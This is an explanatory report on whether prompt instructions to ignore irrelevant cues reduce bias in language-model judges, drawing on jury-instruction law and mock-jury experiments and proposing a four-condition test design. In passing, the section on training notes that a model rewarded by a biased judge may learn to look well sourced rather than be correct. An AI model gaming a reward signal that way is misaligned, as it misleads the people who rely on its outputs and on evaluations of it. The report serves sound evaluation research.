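# Do instructions to ignore information reduce bias in language model judges?

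## What it means to tell a judge to ignore something

A language model is a computer program that reads text and writes text in reply. When people use one to grade an answer, an essay or the record of another program's work, it is called a model judge (researchers usually write "LLM-as-a-judge"). Model judges are faster and cheaper than human graders, but their verdicts also depend on things that should not count, such as a line naming the author, a tidy layout, or which of two answers comes first. A common remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the judge to ignore the thing in question. Courts have long given jurors the same kind of instruction, and lawyers have argued for most of a century about whether it works.

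### Model judges and their uses

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists three forms of model judging: scoring one answer, choosing between two, and ranking a longer list. The experiments on ignoring information mostly use the first two.

In the scoring format, the judge is given a single answer and returns a number. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical prompt, which contains the task, the answer, a reference answer worth 5 points and a rubric for each score from 1 to 5. The judge must write feedback before giving its number. In the comparison format, the judge gets two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Some prompts force a choice, and others allow a tie.

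The format affects how a bias shows up. When a judge scores a single answer, it has no other answer to compare it with, so the score can shift more easily. Li and colleagues began their study after grading a financial advice assistant and noticing that adding one sample answer worth 4 points to the prompt shifted the scores of unrelated answers. When a judge compares two answers, a disturbance that affects both equally should mostly cancel out, but one that affects only one answer can bias the result. Allowing ties also matters, because a judge can then comply with an instruction to ignore something by declining to choose.

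Researchers use model judges to rank systems in benchmarks, and developers use them in training. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), comparisons are central to collecting the preferences used to align a model, while single scores matter more for reward modeling (building the automatic signal that a model is trained to maximize) and for grading students' work. Companies also use judges in production systems to filter content or decide whether a draft needs another revision, according to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026). A biased judge misranks systems in a benchmark. In training the damage can spread, because a model that earns higher rewards for looking well sourced may learn to look that way.

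### What can sway a verdict

In this report, a cue is any information that the judge can see but that should not affect the verdict. Most of the cues researchers have tested belong to one of four families.

Some of the information a judge may be told to ignore concerns identity and source. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) added a line about the supposed origin of each answer in a pair, without changing the answers themselves. The judges tended to favor answers labeled "human" over those labeled "LLM", and both over those labeled "unknown". On factual questions, they favored answers labeled "expert" most. Their written explanations almost never mentioned the labels, so a judge's stated reasons are a poor guide to what influenced its decision.

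Others concern style and presentation, such as length, layout, a confident tone or citations. In one example from *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026), judges compare two answers to the question of whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Both answers say "yes" based on the same evidence, but one adds a citation block that only repeats sentences already in the answer, so the right verdict is a tie. With a plain prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 picked the version with citations 85.8% of the time on 200 such pairs.

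Answer order is a separate category. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed judges 500 pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached the same verdict both times on 87.4% of the pairs.

The last family is earlier scores and opinions. Kapetanovic and colleagues told judges that an answer was a revision and gave its previous score, a number drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4 out of 5. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's scores fell by 0.7 points on average, and the share of answers that passed fell by 22 percentage points, compared with a prompt that lacked these details. An opinion can also change a judge's verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges tools to inspect the results of another program's work. In one case the judge opened a database, confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, and passed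 the job. When the prompt also said that an expert had found the job incomplete, the same judge confirmed the same 200 rows but failed the job.

These categories can overlap. Yin and colleagues insert invented references to university research into wrong answers, a cue that changes the answer's presentation and also appeals to authority.

### Four lines to add to a prompt

Suppose a team wants to compare two answers to the question whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with aspirin. Its prompt might read:

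> Read the question and the two answers. Choose the better answer, considering whether it is correct and how easily a reader could check it. Reply "A", "B" or "Tie". A pharmacist wrote answer A and a language model wrote answer B. Answer B ends with three references.

The team worries that the note and the references will sway the judge. It could add any of these lines:

| Kind of line | Wording |
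|---|---|
| Disregard instruction | "Ignore the note about who wrote each answer." |
| Limiting instruction | "Use the references only to decide how easily a reader could check the answer, not to decide whether it is correct." |
| General appeal to fairness | "Be fair and objective." |
| Bias warning | "Judges often favor answers by people with professional credentials. Guard against this." |

To obey an instruction to disregard a note, a judge must give the note no weight and reach the verdict it would have reached without it. This standard is demanding but clear, because the team can delete the note, run the judge again and compare the verdicts.

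A limiting instruction is harder to follow and to check. The judge must use the references for one part of the verdict and ignore them for another, so deleting them does not produce the right verdict to compare against. The judge must answer two questions separately (is it true, and can I check it?) and then combine the answers into a single letter.

The appeal to fairness doesn't specify what information to ignore. The judge has to work out which features of the prompt are unfair to use, and it could reasonably treat a pharmacist's training as a fair reason to trust an answer about drugs. The bias warning is more specific because it identifies a tendency, but it doesn't state how large the tendency is or how much to correct for it. If a judge that was never going to favor the pharmacist makes a correction anyway, it will underrate the pharmacist's answer because of its label.

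Prompts used in practice blend these types. Yin and colleagues test a bias warning that they call "bias-aware prompting", in which they describe one bias to the judge before it reads the answers. Zhao and colleagues wrote a series of increasingly strict instructions about citations. A mild one, close to a bias warning, tells the judge not to prefer a response "merely because it looks cited". The next is nearer to a limiting instruction. It tells the judge to ignore citation formatting, source labels and length by themselves, and to consider them only where they change correctness or supply information the task needs. The strictest requires the judge to declare a tie whenever both answers reach the same correct conclusion, even if one supports it better. This rules out a real difference in quality along with the formatting, and Zhao and colleagues present it as a stress test that they do not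 recommend for use.

### The courtroom counterpart

Courts keep some relevant evidence from jurors. Lawyers often cannot use hearsay, a statement somebody made outside the courtroom, to prove that what the person said is true. A defendant in an American criminal trial has a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them, but cannot cross-examine an accomplice who confessed and declines to testify. A court may also exclude a suspect's statements if the police questioned the suspect without giving the warnings the law requires. Lawyers try to settle such points before the jury hears anything, but sometimes a witness mentions the evidence before they have done so, and sometimes the evidence is proper for one purpose and improper for another.

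The law has a separate instruction for each of these situations, as the legal scholar David Sklansky explains in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013). An instruction to disregard applies when jurors have already heard something inadmissible, and it removes that evidence from the case entirely. The Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Ruling on Objections*, a model text for federal trial judges in the western United States, has the judge tell jurors that "you must not consider the evidence that I told you to disregard". A limiting instruction leaves the evidence in but restricts how jurors may use it. The Ninth Circuit's *2.12 Evidence for Limited Purpose* directs jurors to consider such evidence "only for that limited purpose and not for any other purpose". Evidence may also be admissible against one party but not another. In either case, the US Code's *Rule 105* (2012), one of the Federal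 Rules of Evidence, requires the court to instruct the jury on the limit if a party asks in time.

The other two lines in the table have courtroom versions too. The Ninth Circuit's *1.1 Duty of Jury* tells jurors to act "fairly and impartially" and includes an optional passage warning them of unconscious biases, meaning preferences that people may consciously reject and still act on. The judges and lawyers who maintain these instructions do not think general wording is always enough. In their commentary on the Ninth Circuit's *1.4 What is Not Evidence*, they advise the judge to respond at once when jurors have heard something damaging, and to refer to the specific statement.

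A criminal conviction can depend on an instruction to ignore evidence, as in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Samia v. United States* (2023). Three men were tried together over a contract killing. One of them, Carl Stillwell, had confessed to driving the van and had named Adam Samia as the gunman, but Stillwell did not testify. A federal agent recounted the confession with "the other person" in place of Samia's name, and the trial judge twice told jurors to use it only against Stillwell. The jury convicted all three men. The Supreme Court upheld Samia's conviction, citing historical practice, its own precedents and the general presumption that jurors follow their instructions. It gave other examples of that presumption. Jurors may learn of an earlier conviction that could lengthen the sentence, but must not consider it when deciding guilt. They may also hear a statement that police took in violation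 of the *Miranda* rules, but only to decide whether the defendant is a believable witness.

The Court made a narrow exception to the presumption in *Bruton v. United States* in 1968. If one defendant's confession names the other outright and the one who confessed does not testify, the risk that jurors will use it against the other is too great for an instruction to cure.

In 1949, Justice Robert Jackson doubted that such instructions work. His separate opinion in *Krulewitch v. United States*, a conspiracy case, described how defendants in such trials face a jumble of other people's acts and statements, some of which they may never have known about. He called it naive to assume that instructions could undo the resulting prejudice, an assumption that "all practicing lawyers know to be unmitigated fiction". Judges and scholars have quoted the line ever since. Sklansky describes the settled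 view among them as being that the instructions do not work, but trials depend on them, so courts must pretend that they do. He thinks this is too gloomy, and that the instructions probably do work, though imperfectly and better under some conditions than others. Experiments with mock jurors are better evidence on this question than the presumption that jurors follow instructions, which courts adopted in order to run trials and not as a finding about jurors.

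Much of the evidence that courts exclude is informative. The Supreme Court remarked in *Samia* that a defendant's own statement, taken in breach of the rules, can be among the most compelling evidence of guilt. Jurors who use it anyway may be trying to reach the right verdict. By contrast, Marioriyad and colleagues invented the labels they attached to their texts, and Kapetanovic and colleagues used random numbers as the earlier scores in their experiments. Using these labels or scores did not make a language model judge more accurate, though nobody had told the judge that they were invented or random.

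### Relevant for one purpose, irrelevant for another

Outside such experiments, few cues are irrelevant to every grading criterion. Adding a citation does not make an answer correct, so a judge grading only correctness should not count it. But a team that grades traceability, which is whether a reader can follow each claim back to its support, has to look at the citations. Even then, an answer can display citations without fully supporting its claim. Zhao and colleagues use the question of where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled, to which two answers both give Coahuila, Mexico. One displays citations but leaves out a link in the chain of evidence, while the other has no citations but sets out the whole chain. A judge that grades support should prefer the answer without citations, but a judge that has learned only to discount everything resembling a source may see no difference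 between them.

Other cues are also relevant to some judgments and not to others. The date of a text has little to do with the quality of a short story but may matter a good deal for medical advice. An earlier score from a competent grader is evidence about the answer, and Kapetanovic and colleagues note that seeing earlier scores can help human raters calibrate their own. A team might still want a second judge to ignore that score, because a second opinion that relies on the first is not much of a check on it. Answer order is the exception, since it is hard to think of an ordinary comparison in which coming first is a merit. A team therefore has to decide what the verdict is for before it can assess whether an instruction worked, and that decision also determines whether it needs a disregard instruction or a limiting one.

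An instruction to ignore a cue can have several outcomes. The cue may stop affecting verdicts, or some of its effect may remain, which is called residual bias. The cue may gain influence because the instruction drew attention to it, which is called backfire. The judge may also overcorrect, so that the pharmacist's answer now loses because it came from a pharmacist. Telling these outcomes apart requires verdicts with and without the cue, each with and without the instruction. The instruction may also reduce the judge's resolution, its ability to distinguish answers that really differ in quality. As Zhao and colleagues tightened their wording, weaker answers stopped winning because of their citations, but some judges began to call ties between answers that human annotators could tell apart. Tests of such an instruction should therefore measure both how much of the cue's influence it removes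 and how much resolution the judge loses.

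## How to measure whether an instruction to ignore worked

Suppose the team with the ibuprofen question collects a few hundred similar comparisons and adds the line telling the judge to ignore who wrote each answer. The pharmacists' answers now win less often. The judge may have stopped using the label, or the extra line may have made it call more ties whether or not an answer carries a label. To tell these explanations apart, the team has to run the same comparisons in four ways.

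### Four conditions

| | No cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | A | B |
| Instruction | C | D |

Each letter stands for the average verdict in that condition, such as the percentage of comparisons that the pharmacists' answers win, or their mean score. The answers themselves stay the same throughout. Then:

- original bias = B − A
- residual bias = D − C
- share removed = 1 − (D − C) / (B − A)

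Suppose the pharmacists' answers win 50% of the time without the label and 70% with it. When the judge is instructed to ignore the label, those rates become 48% and 53%. The original bias is 20 points and the residual bias is 5, so the instruction removed 1 − 5/20, or 75%, of the bias.

If D had been 78%, the residual bias would be 30 points, which is larger than the label's original effect. The instruction would have backfired, and the share removed would be −50%. If D had been 40%, the instruction would have overcorrected. The label would put the pharmacists at an 8-point disadvantage, and the share removed would be 140%, so a share above 100% is not a good result.

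Because the share is a ratio, it becomes erratic when the original bias is small. If a cue's effect is 1 point before the instruction and 2 points after it, the share is −100%, though both numbers may be noise. Reports of the share should therefore include the two differences as well. If the cue did not sway the judge before the instruction, the comparison can only show whether the instruction created a bias.

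### What a missing condition hides

Without A, the team has no neutral baseline. It can see that the instruction moved verdicts from B to D, but it can't tell a partial correction from an overcorrection.

Without B, the team can only compare D with A, which tests whether the instruction removes the bias completely. An instruction that removes nine tenths of the bias fails that test, as does one that removes none. If D and A match, the cue may have had no effect even without the instruction. Some mock-jury experiments omit B.

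Comparing D with B tests whether the instruction works at all. This is usually the more useful question, but the comparison mixes two effects:

D − B = [(D − C) − (B − A)] + (C − A)

The part in square brackets is the change in bias. The last term is the shift that the instruction causes when there is nothing to ignore, for instance because it makes the judge stricter or more generous with everyone. Separating the two requires condition C.

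Kapetanovic and colleagues ran all four conditions on one summarization task with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using a warning to disregard any earlier scores. The mean scores, out of 5, were:

| | No earlier score shown | Low earlier score shown |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 4.245 | 3.817 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 |

The warning did not reduce the bias. The earlier score lowered the average by 0.43 points without the warning and by 0.46 points with it, so the share removed is about −7%, which is too close to zero to call a backfire. Condition C is needed to see this, because the warning raised scores by 0.26 points even when the prompt contained no earlier score. Someone who had only A, B and D, and used A in place of C, would see the average fall from 4.25 to 3.82 and rise to 4.04 with the warning, and would report that the warning had removed about half of the bias. A company that looked only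 at the average might also think it had solved the problem, because 4.04 is back above the pass mark of 4.

### A wiretap and no condition C

Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024), in *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, tested instructions to disregard evidence on 1,432 Americans who took part online as mock jurors. In the main case, a man is accused of stealing $5,200 from his employer's safe. Participants listened to about five minutes of evidence, balanced so that reasonable people could reach either verdict. Some also heard about an unauthorized wiretap in which the defendant admitted the theft. In some of those groups, the judge then ruled the wiretap inadmissible and did one of four things: simply told jurors to disregard it, acknowledged that disregarding it is difficult and asked them to make an effort to neutralize its influence, explained the constitutional violation, or offered them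 50 cents for reaching the same verdict as most people who had never heard about the wiretap.

The reported odds convert to conviction rates. Without the wiretap, the odds of conviction were 1.28 to 1, which is a conviction rate of 56% (1.28/2.28). The wiretap multiplied the odds by 12.52, to about 16 to 1, which is a rate of 94%.

| Group | Odds relative to no wiretap | Conviction rate | Share of effect removed (with A in place of C) |
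|---|---|---|---|
| No wiretap | 1 | 56% | |
| Wiretap, no instruction | 12.52 | 94% | 0% |
| Plain admonition | 3.63 | 82% | 31% |
| Legal reason explained | 3.70 | 83% | 30% |
| Bonus payment | 2.40 | 75% | 49% |
| Request to neutralize | 2.31 | 75% | 51% |

All four groups convicted significantly less often than jurors who heard the wiretap without any instruction, and significantly more often than jurors who never heard it. Measured by conviction rates, the plain admonition removed about a third of the effect and the request to neutralize removed about half. These shares depend on the scale. Statisticians often compare odds on a logarithmic scale, which accounts for how little room a rate of 94% has to rise. On that scale, the admonition removed about half of the effect and the request to neutralize removed about two thirds.

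A bigger problem is that nobody in the experiment received an instruction without also hearing inadmissible evidence. If a judge's words about fairness make jurors more reluctant to convict anyone, C, the conviction rate in that missing condition, would be below 56%. If C were 46%, the plain admonition would have reduced the bias only from 38 points to 36.

The other half of the experiment gives some reason to take this seriously. Engel and colleagues first used a different kind of inadmissible evidence, the defendant's criminal record. They tried five versions, with a coworker or a police officer as the witness, and none significantly raised the conviction rate. In one version they had also given jurors the same four kinds of instruction, even though there turned out to be no detectable bias to correct. Those four groups convicted at rates between 40% and 48%, compared with 56% among jurors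 who had heard nothing about a record. The rate was lowest among jurors asked to neutralize. Its difference from the baseline was just significant on its own, but not after correction for multiple tests, which accounts for the differences that appear by chance when researchers make many comparisons.

Because the record had no detectable effect, these groups are the closest in the data to condition C. They suggest that the instructions may have made jurors more lenient overall, but the evidence is weak. All four groups are compared with the same baseline group, which may have convicted more often than usual by chance, and none differed significantly from jurors who heard the record with no instruction.

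The researchers also recruited the theft groups in separate waves, with the baseline jurors first, the uninstructed wiretap group later and the instructed wiretap groups last, so comparisons between these waves are not randomized. The effect of the wiretap itself still looks real. In a second version of the case, which added a charge of arson, the groups with and without the wiretap came from the same wave, and the wiretap raised convictions from about 53% to 95%.

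Condition C, which gives the instruction when there is nothing to ignore, is awkward in a courtroom because a judge cannot sensibly tell jurors to forget a phone call that nobody has mentioned. With a model judge, it requires only another run. The wording "ignore any note about who wrote each answer" works whether or not there is a note, whereas "ignore the note" is confusing when there isn't one.

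### What a test of model judges needs

The versions of an item with and without the cue should differ in nothing else. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) says that if a change preserves an answer's facts and logic, an unbiased judge gives both versions the same score on average, and it calls any systematic departure from this scoring bias. It is hard to make sure that a change does preserve the facts and logic. A citation block may add information, and a more confident rewrite may drop a caveat that the answer needed. The problem is acute for judges that rate edited photographs, because an added sticker can cover the object the editor was supposed to change. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) had people and other models check samples of the altered images, and they tested the checking models on edits they had deliberately spoiled. Labels such as those Marioriyad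 and colleagues used are easier to handle, because researchers can move a label from one answer to the other without changing the text.

Each pair should also appear in both orders. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges picked the better of two summaries, and swapping the order changed the winner for between 24% and 53% of the pairs. If the labeled answer always came second, a judge that favors the first answer would seem less influenced by labels than it is. When order is itself the bias being measured, the four conditions have to change, because every comparison has an order. A and B become the two orders without the instruction, and C and D the two orders with it. A judge that always answers "tie" would have no residual bias on any measure, so the tie rate should appear next to the bias.

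A result from one wording of the instruction may not hold for another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two prompts that asked for the same judgment in different styles led to different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges on each item four times, twice with each of two wordings, so that they could subtract a judge's disagreement with itself from its disagreement across wordings. Rewording still reduced agreement on all four tasks, most of all when the judge had to give a rating from 1 to 5. They also warn that a very inconsistent judge can look robust in such a test, because its agreement is already too low to fall much further. A team should therefore try several phrasings of its disregard instruction and report how much the results vary.

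Repeated runs matter most when a study counts changed verdicts instead of comparing averages. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then ran the same setup again. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed between a win, a loss and a tie, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes changed. That is only 6.7 points more than unchanged reruns of the two setups, with and without the instruction, would produce.

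Huang and colleagues told Gemini 3.5 which model had supposedly made an edit, and its ratings of how well the edit followed instructions changed by an average of 1.8 points out of 10, up or down. A sham version with no cue changed the ratings by about as much. Without that comparison, researchers could have mistaken the whole change for an effect of the cue.

A precise measurement requires many different items, even if each item is run many times. Kapetanovic and colleagues made 192,000 calls in their main experiment but used only 20 texts, so they based their margins of error on the variation between texts. For Claude-4.5-Sonnet, the average drop of 0.7 points had a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 1.1. That interval is wide for thousands of calls, and more calls on the same texts would do little to narrow it.

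The test pairs also need to vary in how far apart the two texts are in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) used texts that people had already graded, so the true gap in each pair was known, and found that position bias occurs mostly when the two texts are close in quality. A test with only large gaps would show little bias to correct, while a test with only close pairs would overstate the bias for a team whose real pairs are seldom close. Measuring resolution, as Zhao and colleagues do, also requires pairs with a real gap.

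### Accuracy on items built to mislead

Many studies measure accuracy on trick questions instead of using the four conditions. Yin and colleagues always attach invented citations to the wrong answer and report only how often the judge picks the right one. When they added a warning about this bias, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 4 26B rose from 51.0% to 74.8%.

The warning clearly raised accuracy on this test, but that rise does not measure how much less the citations swayed the judge. The warning might have prompted the judge to check facts more carefully, which would have raised accuracy on pairs without citations too. Or the judge might have started to distrust any answer with a citation. Since the cited answer is always wrong here, a judge that always picked the other one would score 100% without reading either. The test also has no version of the pairs without citations, so it is unknown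 how much of the original error rate was due to the citations rather than to hard questions.

A fairer test puts the cue, such as a citation, on the right answer in half of the pairs and on the wrong answer in the other half. A judge that ignores the cue is, on average, equally accurate in both halves. Suppose that after a warning, a judge is 75% accurate when the wrong answer has the citation. If it is also 75% accurate when the right answer has the citation, the warning has worked. If it is 90% accurate there, it still favors cited answers, and if it is 60% accurate, it now penalizes them. The result for Gemma is compatible with all three possibilities. Zhao and colleagues include pairs with the cue on the right answer in their benchmark.

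### When no difference turns up

Some bias may remain even if a test finds no statistically significant difference between C and D, because the test may have been too small to detect it.

Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify 219 messages in a system that checks whether companies' messages comply with content rules. Showing it an earlier wrong label lowered its accuracy by 7.8 points. With a warning to disregard the label, its accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the label was there, so the label's estimated effect was zero. But the 95% interval runs from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6, so the warning could have left nearly two thirds of the original loss in place. Some individual classifications also changed despite the warning. The judge gave seven messages the wrong label when it was shown, after classifying them correctly without it. Since overall accuracy stayed the same,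 at least as many others must have gone from wrong to right.

The same data do support the more modest claim that the warning helped. Compared with no warning, it improved the effect on accuracy by 7.8 points, with an interval from 1.8 to 13.7, but nobody knows how completely it removed the bias. To claim that a bias is gone, a team should decide beforehand how much remaining bias it can tolerate, say 2 points, and then test enough items for the whole interval to fit inside that limit.

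Another common mistake is to conclude that the instruction reduced the bias because B − A is significant and D − C is not. Supporting that conclusion requires testing the difference between the two differences, which takes more data than people expect. With 200 independent verdicts in each condition and rates near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points for the residual bias and 14 for the change in bias. Using the same items in every condition usually narrows both margins.

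In the first version that Engel and colleagues tried, hearing about a defendant's criminal record multiplied mock jurors' odds of convicting by 0.87, and the reported statistics imply a 95% interval from roughly 0.5 to 1.6. If the baseline conviction rate is 56%, a true increase to 67% would fit within that range. The 2024 paper concludes that learning of a record does not bias jurors against the defendant. The journal version, *Who is afraid of the pink elephant?* (Engel, Golder and Rahal, 2026), makes the weaker claim that the researchers "failed to show" such a bias. The estimates from the five versions differed in direction, which makes a large effect unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a small one.

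## What mock-jury experiments found

Psychologists have tested instructions to disregard information since the 1950s. Real juries deliberate in private, and no court would try a case twice to test an instruction. Researchers therefore present volunteers with an invented trial and vary the judge's instructions.

### The standard experiment

Researchers write a short case, usually one that could go either way on the admissible evidence. Volunteers, often university students, read, listen to or watch it. One group gets only the admissible evidence. Another group also gets damaging information, followed by a lawyer's objection and the judge's instruction to disregard it. Participants then give their verdicts, in most studies without discussion.

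Wilson, Spellman and York (2014) note in *Beyond Instructions to Disregard* that some researchers add a group in which the judge overrules the objection, so jurors may use the evidence. The design then includes conditions A (no evidence), a version of B (evidence without the instruction) and D (evidence and instruction), but not C (the instruction with nothing to ignore).

Wilson and colleagues suspected that the overruled objection was a poor version of B, because an objection may itself lead jurors to think the evidence matters. They showed 225 students the trial of a man accused of paying for the murder of his pregnant lover. While testifying, he accidentally reveals that he had tried to warn her, although he had earlier denied any recent contact.

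| What jurors heard | Guilty verdicts | Certainty of guilt (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| No admission | 16% | 3.6 |
| Admission, no objection | 42% | 5.2 |
| Admission, objection overruled | 51% | 5.5 |
| Admission, instruction to disregard | 22% | 4.5 |
| Admission, then a 30-second fault in the tape | 24% | 4.3 |

The instruction removed about 77% of the admission's effect on verdicts (using A in place of C) and about 44% of its effect on certainty. The instructed jurors did not convict significantly more often than jurors who never heard the admission, but they were significantly more certain of guilt. Whether they seem to have followed the instruction therefore depends on whether one looks at the verdicts or the certainty ratings.

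The fault in the tape lowered convictions almost as much as the instruction did, perhaps because it distracted people. The group with the overruled objection had the same interruption, during which the experimenter explained what had happened in court, yet it convicted most often. The interruption alone is therefore unlikely to explain the instruction's effect.

### Insurance, criminal records and wiretaps

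The best-known evidence that instructions to disregard information can backfire comes from the University of Chicago Jury Project. Broeder (1959) had people eligible for jury service listen to a recorded trial about a car collision that had injured a passenger, and 28 of 30 mock juries found for the passenger. According to Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, juries awarded an average of $33,000 when they learned the driver had no insurance and $37,000 when they learned the driver was insured. The average rose to $46,000 when juries learned the driver was insured and then heard an objection and an instruction to disregard that fact.

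The original bias is therefore $4,000 and the residual bias $13,000, which makes the share removed −225%. That figure is unreliable because thirty juries split three ways leave about ten in each group, and one or two generous juries could shift an average by thousands of dollars. The baseline is not neutral either, because jurors who know that a driver is uninsured may hold down the award out of sympathy. Saying nothing about insurance would not have solved this problem, since Sklansky cites recordings of real civil juries in Arizona whose members often speculated about insurance even when nobody had mentioned it. Broeder blamed the "fuss" over the insurance, but that included both the objection and the instruction, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

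Cornish and Sealy (1973) found that instructions worked much better with criminal records. In both a rape case and a theft case, mock jurors convicted more often after hearing of a previous conviction, but only when it was for a similar offense. An instruction to disregard the conviction eliminated this effect. Sklansky found that some later writers described the instruction in this study as having worked in the rape case but not in the theft case, others as having helped only slightly, and others as having done nothing.

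Courts also let jurors hear about a defendant's criminal record, but only to judge whether the defendant is a truthful witness. Wissler and Saks (1985) tested an instruction limiting mock jurors to that use. The previous conviction did not change how credible the jurors found the defendant, but it did make them more likely to think the defendant guilty. The experiment had no condition in which jurors heard about the conviction without the instruction, so it does not show whether the instruction helped.

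The effect of an instruction also depends on the other evidence in the case. Sue, Smith and Caldwell (1973) varied the strength of that evidence in a trial with an inadmissible recording. The recording biased jurors when the other evidence was weak, and the judge's instruction did not prevent this. It made no difference when the other evidence was strong, regardless of what the judge did. Similarly, answer order affects language model judges mostly when the two texts are close in quality.

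Wolf and Montgomery (1977) tested whether a judge should be emphatic when telling jurors to disregard testimony. Jurors ignored a police officer's testimony when the judge only ruled it inadmissible, but when the judge also strongly admonished them to disregard it, the testimony influenced them and they reported a greater desire to consider it. Sklansky objects that the ruling made little sense, since the judge excluded the testimony because the officer's stakeout supposedly did not legally extend to what he had seen the defendant do. Jurors may react differently to a firm order when they can understand the reason for it.

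Kassin and Sommers (1997) varied the reason itself. Students read about a man charged with murdering his estranged wife and a neighbor, on weak evidence. Some also read about a wiretapped phone call in which he incriminated himself. Wistrich and colleagues report the conviction rates:

| Ruling on the wiretap | Conviction rate | Share of effect removed (with A in place of C) |
|---|---|---|
| No wiretap in the case | 24% | |
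| Admissible | 79% | 0% |
| Inadmissible, police had no warrant | 55% | 44% |
| Inadmissible, recording inaudible | 24% | 100% |

Sensible jurors would discount an inaudible recording without being asked, because it is poor evidence even if a judge admits it. The last row is therefore weak evidence that the instruction worked, though researchers often cite it as a complete success. To isolate the instruction's effect, the experiment would have needed a group that knew the recording was inaudible but was still free to use it. The missing-warrant row is a better test, because a missing warrant does not make a confession less believable. In that case, the instruction removed less than half of the confession's effect.

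*Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) describes two experiments in which Fein, McCloskey and Tomlinson (1997) made mock jurors suspicious of why they were hearing the information. In one, a newspaper article included the defense lawyer's doubts about why the press was printing incriminating details. In the other, the defense lawyer objected to the evidence and questioned the prosecutor's motives for raising it. In both, suspicious jurors convicted about as often as jurors who had never encountered the information. An instruction alone did not stop the information from influencing jurors. A trial judge could not use this method, because questioning one side's motives would give that side grounds for appeal.

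A judge's explanation does not always help jurors disregard evidence. Pickel (1995) found that jurors disregarded hearsay whether or not the judge explained the rule against it, but disregarded a previous conviction only when the judge gave no explanation.

### What the studies show together

Mock-jury experiments have produced mixed results. In the 33 published studies that Sklansky lists, some instructions to ignore information worked, some failed and some backfired, and researchers have rarely reproduced one another's specific results. Many legal scholars and psychologists think this research shows that the instructions fail. *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* (2025) cites a review by Lieberman and Arndt (2000), who concluded that jurors did not follow the instructions in most studies. Sklansky finds the results far too varied to support that conclusion.

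Scholars have classified the same study differently. Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan (1981), in *Inadmissible evidence and juror verdicts*, showed a videotaped trial to 288 mock jurors and collected verdicts before and after deliberation. Sklansky says the jurors obeyed an instruction to disregard evidence for the prosecution but not evidence for the defense. Wistrich and colleagues list the experiment as one in which the instructions had no effect. Both descriptions could be accurate if the prosecution's evidence never swayed the jurors much.

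*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006), the broadest meta-analysis of these experiments, pooled 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and an instruction to disregard it did not eliminate the effect. The paper describes the remaining effect as small but robust, whichever side the evidence favored.

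The remaining effect of evidence that helped the prosecution was larger when the judge gave no reason for ruling it inadmissible, or said it had been obtained illegally, than when the judge explained that it was unreliable, hearsay or irrelevant. The effect was also smaller when the judge gave a general reminder at the end of the trial to disregard anything inadmissible, and when jurors deliberated, though only four tests measured verdicts after deliberation. These comparisons are between studies that also differ in other ways, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment like Kassin and Sommers's, which varied the reason within a single case.

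A small remaining effect does not show how much an instruction removed, since the evidence may have had little effect to begin with. Another meta-analysis, by Nietzel, McCarthy and Kerr, compared jurors who received instructions with jurors who did not. *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* reports that it found an average correlation of 0.07 across 150 effect sizes. If about half of all jurors convict, this corresponds to a gap of about 7 percentage points between the two groups' conviction rates, such as 46.5% against 53.5%. But this average can hide large effects, because instructions that backfire cancel out instructions that work.

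Sklansky argues that flaws in the experiments make instructions look less effective than they are. One flaw is that some experiments lack condition B. He gives five examples, including Wissler and Saks's experiment. A meta-analysis can reduce this problem by analyzing each kind of comparison separately, but it cannot supply the missing group.

Another flaw is that jurors in at least 22 of the 33 studies gave their verdicts without discussing the case. Kerwin and Shaffer (1994) found that an instruction worked completely for jurors who deliberated and only partially for those who did not. Deliberating jurors changed their verdicts without changing their private beliefs about the defendant, so experiments that measure jurors' beliefs may miss the effect. In other studies, mock jurors reminded each other to set the evidence aside. Sklansky writes that no evidence suggests that deliberation has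 the opposite effect, but Wistrich and colleagues cite an experiment by Hans and Doob in which deliberation increased the influence of a previous conviction. The meta-analysis includes only four relevant tests, too few to settle whether deliberation helps.

Some of the instructions were also badly worded. Greene and Dodge (1995) told jurors to use a defendant's record only to help determine who had robbed a bank. But the case depended on that question, so a juror could follow the instruction exactly and still reason that a convicted criminal was probably the robber. Pooling results across studies does not fix this problem. Jurors may also fail to notice an instruction. In *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory and decision-making* (2024), a judge's warning about misinformation had no effect on verdicts or memory errors. Only 6.5% of participants mentioned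 the warning when they summarized the judge's instructions, and 25% did not remember receiving it even when asked about it directly.

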